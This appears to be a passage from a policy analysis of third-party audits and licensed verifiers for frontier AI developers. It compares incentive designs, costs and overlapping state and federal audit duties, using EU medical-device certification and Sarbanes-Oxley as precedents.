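| What the assessor loses | Perhaps its licence and clients; the law shields it from most lawsuits by victims | Reputation, and perhaps some control to its supervisor, but not its members | Money, up to the policy limit |
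| What other developers lose | Little, unless they used the same IVO and need a new one | They may face stricter rules | They may pay higher premiums |
| Who pays for a $2 billion loss | Meridian, if it is liable | Meridian, if it is liable | The insurer, if Meridian is liable |
| Who bears most of a $2 trillion loss | Victims and taxpayers | Victims and taxpayers | Victims and taxpayers |

For the $2 billion loss, the insurer has the best incentive to be accurate, because it pays even if nobody can prove that its assessment was careless. An IVO loses its licence only if officials find fault with its work, and an industry body's staff might lose nothing. Congress could improve the FRONTIER Act by requiring insurance and letting the insurer, rather than the developer, hire the IVO, because a lenient IVO would then cost its own client money.

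No assessor could pay more than a tiny part of the $2 trillion loss. A single industry body might still be useful, since it could set the same minimum precautions for every developer, including ones too expensive for an insurer to demand. But it would need a supervisor able to reject weak rules, and the government would still need the power to stop a dangerous release.

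## Does private verification avoid bureaucracy?

Supporters of IVOs promise less bureaucracy as well as better checks. Every audit requires somebody to produce documents and somebody else to read them, so the promise means little without a test of how much is too much. Outsiders could check a scheme for overreach by asking four questions:

- Do the rules grow beyond their purpose? Someone could list the requirements every year and ask which danger each one reduces.
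- Does the scheme cost more than it is worth? That means comparing the price of audits with the harm they are likely to prevent.
- How long do companies wait between asking for an assessment and getting one?
- Does paperwork replace judgement? It does if the auditor's file would look the same whether the model was safe or dangerous.

Private verification could reduce each problem or recreate it in a different office.

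| Problem | How private verifiers could limit it | How they could reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing rules | The law gives the licensing body narrow powers | The licensing office writes rules for verifiers, who pass the burden on to developers |
| High cost | Verifiers compete on price, and high thresholds exempt small companies | Verifiers earn more from longer audits |
| Delay | A developer can go to another verifier | Verifiers must prepare application files and wait for a licence |
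| Paperwork | Government sets the outcome and leaves the method open | Verifiers follow checklists to protect themselves |

Ball expects competition to counter regulation's tendency to become more complex and expensive, and he would deny his licensing commission broad rule-making power. Competition on price works best when the customer can tell which work is unnecessary. If Meridian's verifier charges $10,000 a day for each auditor and wants ten of them to stay for another 20 working days, the bill rises by $2 million. Meridian may suspect that some of the extra work is unnecessary, but refusing it would be awkward because the government will read the verifier's report. A fixed fee would remove the temptation to prolong the audit, but it would reward the verifier for cutting it short.

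The FRONTIER Act sets a broad outcome and lets IVOs choose their methods. But the text before the U.S. House of Representatives also lets the Under Secretary write any other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the scheme, which is the kind of open-ended power Ball wanted to avoid.

An IVO must describe its methods in its application. It can lose its licence for departing from that plan in a way that impairs its work, or for letting its methods become obsolete. Unless the office approves changes quickly, an IVO with a better test may hesitate to use it. The bill's immunity clause also encourages checklists. An IVO that follows the law and all the Under Secretary's guidance cannot, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct, so following the guidance is safest even when the IVO's own experts would do something else.

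Two older schemes, for medical devices in Europe and company accounts in the United States, show how these pressures work out in practice.

### Europe's notified bodies

A company that wants to sell breast implants or pacemakers in the European Union needs a certificate from a notified body. Most notified bodies are private firms that a national authority has designated to check medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, as an AI developer would choose and pay an IVO.

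The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) held a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, while filling many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

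TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, but a French appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The old system was fairly quick and cheap, yet PIP's defective implants still passed because the paperwork was in order. A light scheme can let paperwork replace judgement as easily as a heavy one can.

The EU responded with a stricter regulation in 2017. It requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, and it normally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. These are sensible responses to what went wrong at PIP, but the regulation also required every notified body to apply for designation again and most manufacturers of higher-risk devices to get new certificates.

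There were about 80 notified bodies in 2012. Only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021, and 36 by the end of 2022. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. Nearly 23,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, reported in 2022 that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before.

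Manufacturers were partly to blame, since many applied late or sent incomplete files. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the regulation, including its five-year limit on certificates. Private verifiers did not prevent the queue, because governments had to approve the verifiers before the verifiers could approve any devices.

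The FRONTIER Act could create a similar shortage. Its assessment duty starts a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". Licensing one IVO with room for one client would start that year for every very large developer. If there were five such developers and still only one small IVO when the year ended, four could not comply, and each could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress could prevent this by starting the year only when licensed IVOs had enough combined capacity.

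A shortage would do less damage than in medical devices, however, because the bill does not require a developer to get a favourable assessment before releasing a model. Meridian could keep selling its models while it looked for an IVO. Hassabis's proposal would eventually require models to pass tests before release, so the same shortage would delay new models. The requirement may be worth the delay for a very dangerous model, but it makes the supply of assessors much more important.

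### What Sarbanes-Oxley audits cost

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls every year. These are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. At larger listed companies, an outside auditor paid by the company must also give an opinion on the controls. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers and inspects audit firms.

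The SEC originally predicted that the managers' part would cost an average company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee, but the real costs were much higher. The table combines a survey by the consultancy CRA International, which the four largest accounting firms commissioned, with figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO's figures cover all audit fees, and the two sources define company size differently.

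| | Smaller companies | Larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of section 404, first year (CRA) | $1.24 million (market value of $75 million to $700 million) | $8.5 million (above $700 million) |
| Average cost, second year (CRA) | $860,000 | $4.8 million |
| Median audit fees as a share of revenue, 2004 (GAO) | 1.14% (market value up to $75 million) | 0.13% (above $1 billion) |

Large companies paid more in total, but the smallest paid almost nine times as much relative to their revenue. The GAO found a milder effect in 2025. Companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption from the auditor's opinion.

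Costs fell in the second year as companies and auditors learned what to do. They fell again after 2007, when the PCAOB replaced its first auditing standard with one focused on the greatest risks. Auditors had tested too many minor controls under the first standard. In an SEC survey, the average cost for companies that needed an auditor's opinion dropped from $2.87 million to $2.33 million.

This complicates Ball's argument about competition. Four firms audit most large American companies, and they had good reason to test too much after the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Part of the remedy came from a sizeable public supervisor, the PCAOB, which told them to do less. Its budget grew from about $100 million in 2004 to about $400 million in 2025, and companies and brokers pay for most of it through a levy. An AI licensing office would oversee far fewer firms, but it too might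 need enough expertise to tell verifiers which tests to drop.

The evidence on benefits is mixed. Peter Iliev (2010) compared firms on either side of the $75 million threshold, below which companies could delay compliance. He found that Section 404 made companies report their earnings more cautiously but, on balance, reduced the market value of small ones. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) studied small companies that were exempt from needing an auditor's opinion. They estimated that these companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014 but lost $719 million in later earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired.

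So the audits may have been worth their cost even for some small companies, though Iliev's result is a reason for caution. The case for sparing large companies from audits is much weaker. Meridian earns about $10 billion a year, and its audit would cost $13 million at the GAO's rate for large companies. Larkfield, its smaller rival, earns about $133 million a year and would pay $1.5 million at the rate for the smallest companies, which is about 0.2% of the $667 million it spends on development in an average year. AI audits could cost several times as much as financial ones and still be a minor expense for either company.

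### Counting the audits in 2027

Companies often complain about overlapping state and federal rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. So far, the Illinois law is the only one of these that requires audits of frontier developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

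The table shows what Meridian would owe if Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the president signed it in January 2027.

| Source of the audit | When the duty starts | Required or promised in 2027 | Reports in a later full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | One audit, voluntary | Perhaps one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 | None | One, unless federal law displaces it |
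| California, SB 813 | Never compulsory | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Auditor hired by January 2028 | None | One |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | A year after the first suitable IVO gets its licence | None | At least two |

Meridian would therefore face one promised audit in 2027 and no compulsory ones. The accord's audit has no completion date, so it might not produce a report that year. If every scheme were in force by 2029, Meridian would need about five reports a year. The July bill would displace the Illinois audit and reduce the number to four, but a federal law that preserved stronger state rules could keep it at five.

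A developer that runs chatbots for children might need another audit. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two Californian bills, one passed by each house in May, that would require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. The FRONTIER Act would not displace such a law, because it lets states protect minors. A child-safety audit would be hard to merge with the others, since a specialist in biological weapons has little expertise in judging whether a chatbot is suitable for children.

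### Which audits could share a report?

Most of the other reports could overlap. The FRONTIER Act requires almost the same contents in a compliance audit as Illinois does. The main difference is that the Illinois auditor must check compliance with the state's law as well as the developer's framework. One firm could do the work once and add a chapter for Illinois. The accord doesn't require a particular format, so the same report could also go to Meridian's board, provided the auditor had tested whether the controls worked.

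The FRONTIER Act itself duplicates some work. After each IVO assessment, the developer must send the government a summary that includes the IVO's view on whether the developer followed its own framework. The separate compliance audit mainly checks the same thing. Nothing in the bill stops Meridian from hiring its IVO to do both, and one of the IVO's two yearly reports could contain everything the compliance audit needs, which would reduce five reports to two. A compliance audit cannot replace the IVO's assessment, because it does not assess whether the framework is good enough.

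But the bill has no clause accepting one audit in place of another. Its duties are cumulative, so a very large developer must also meet every duty that applies to smaller ones. California's SB 813, as enacted, goes further: the Government Operations Agency must try to avoid duplication by accepting reports prepared for "substantially similar requirements". That clause applies to the agency's requirements for designating IVOs, so it will mainly save verifiers from preparing new documents. It does not oblige Illinois or Washington to accept a report from California.

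Congress could fix this with a sentence allowing an IVO's report to count as the compliance audit if it covers the same requirements. But a single firm would then earn all of Meridian's audit fees, so it would have more to lose by being strict, and no second auditor would look for what it had missed. Letting the IVO rely on evidence from a separate compliance auditor would save less money but preserve a second opinion.

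Even with merged audits, Meridian would need at least 17 documents a year, even in a year without a new model or an incident. Each IVO assessment that recommends changes leads to five documents: the assessment, the developer's reply, the IVO's opinion of that reply, a summary for the government and a version for the public. Two such assessments make ten. The compliance audit and its public version add two, the usual quarterly summaries of risks from internal use add four, and the yearly registration adds one.

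Some of these are valuable, especially the IVO's opinion, which makes it harder for Meridian to ignore a warning. The quarterly summaries look easier to combine with the assessments, since IVOs must cover internal use too. The bill already lets the Under Secretary agree to a different schedule for the summaries.

### The industry's complaints

The strongest complaints about federal audits concerned the June draft, the Great American AI Act. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and said its data-sharing rules could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. But TechNet, another industry group, later called the draft "a constructive starting point" and said the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks.

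The worry about secrets is reasonable, because an auditor that works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. The July bill lets developers restrict how outsiders handle confidential material. A compliance auditor, for example, might have to read documents on the premises without taking notes. Such rules protect secrets but slow audits, so developers who insist on them are partly responsible for the delay.

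Hedger's reference to entrepreneurs is less convincing, because even the June draft required an IVO only for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Obernolte replies in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the July bill concentrates on "the largest developers and most advanced models". Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* adds that developers in the middle tier can use an auditor without an IVO licence. Only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years need any audit.

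Public Citizen, a consumer group, had the opposite complaint about the June draft. J.B. Branch, who works on its technology policy, told the Washington Examiner that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Understaffing seems the more serious risk. Developers would still have to pay for the audits and write the reports even if nobody in government had time to read them, so cutting the licensing office's budget could make the scheme more wasteful.

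### Would smaller companies be drawn in later?

Ball warned in 2025 that a threshold based on today's frontier models would eventually cover smaller firms that might be unable to comply, because the frontier moves so quickly. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and can raise them but not lower them (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*, 2026), so only Congress could extend the audits to smaller companies. But if officials leave the thresholds unchanged, inflation and the growth of the industry will still carry some companies over them.

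This should happen slowly for audits, because cheaper computing makes it easier to train a frontier model without spending $1 billion. The lowest tier is more exposed because it depends only on computing power, and the definition of a frontier model counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A start-up that adapts somebody else's large open-weight model might therefore count as a frontier developer, although the wording is unclear. It would not need an audit, but it would have to follow the bill's basic reporting rules. Congress should clarify the wording before passing the bill.

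A fast-growing company would also face a sudden change. Under the bill, revenue and spending are measured at the start of every month, and once the scheme is running, a developer that crosses the top threshold has 90 days to hire an IVO. That would be very little time if IVOs were as busy as Europe's notified bodies were in 2022. A longer first deadline would help, as would letting the company's existing auditor begin the work.

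In 2010, Congress permanently excused the smallest listed companies from the auditor's opinion required by Sarbanes-Oxley, and in 2012 it gave many newly listed companies up to five years without it. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies stayed small to remain below the threshold for full compliance. An AI developer spending just under $1 billion could similarly delay a project or cut safety research to stay below that amount. The FRONTIER Act counts safety research as development spending if it involves evaluation or security. Excluding safety work from the total would remove the incentive to cut it.

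Customers could also lead companies the law exempts to seek verification. If banks and hospitals got used to seeing an IVO's report from Meridian, they might ask Larkfield for one too. Larkfield could refuse and lose the sale, or pay for an assessment designed for a company 75 times its size. Licensed verifiers could offer smaller developers a cheaper assessment. Competition between verifiers would be most useful here, because a company that can decline to buy an audit has more power to keep the price down.
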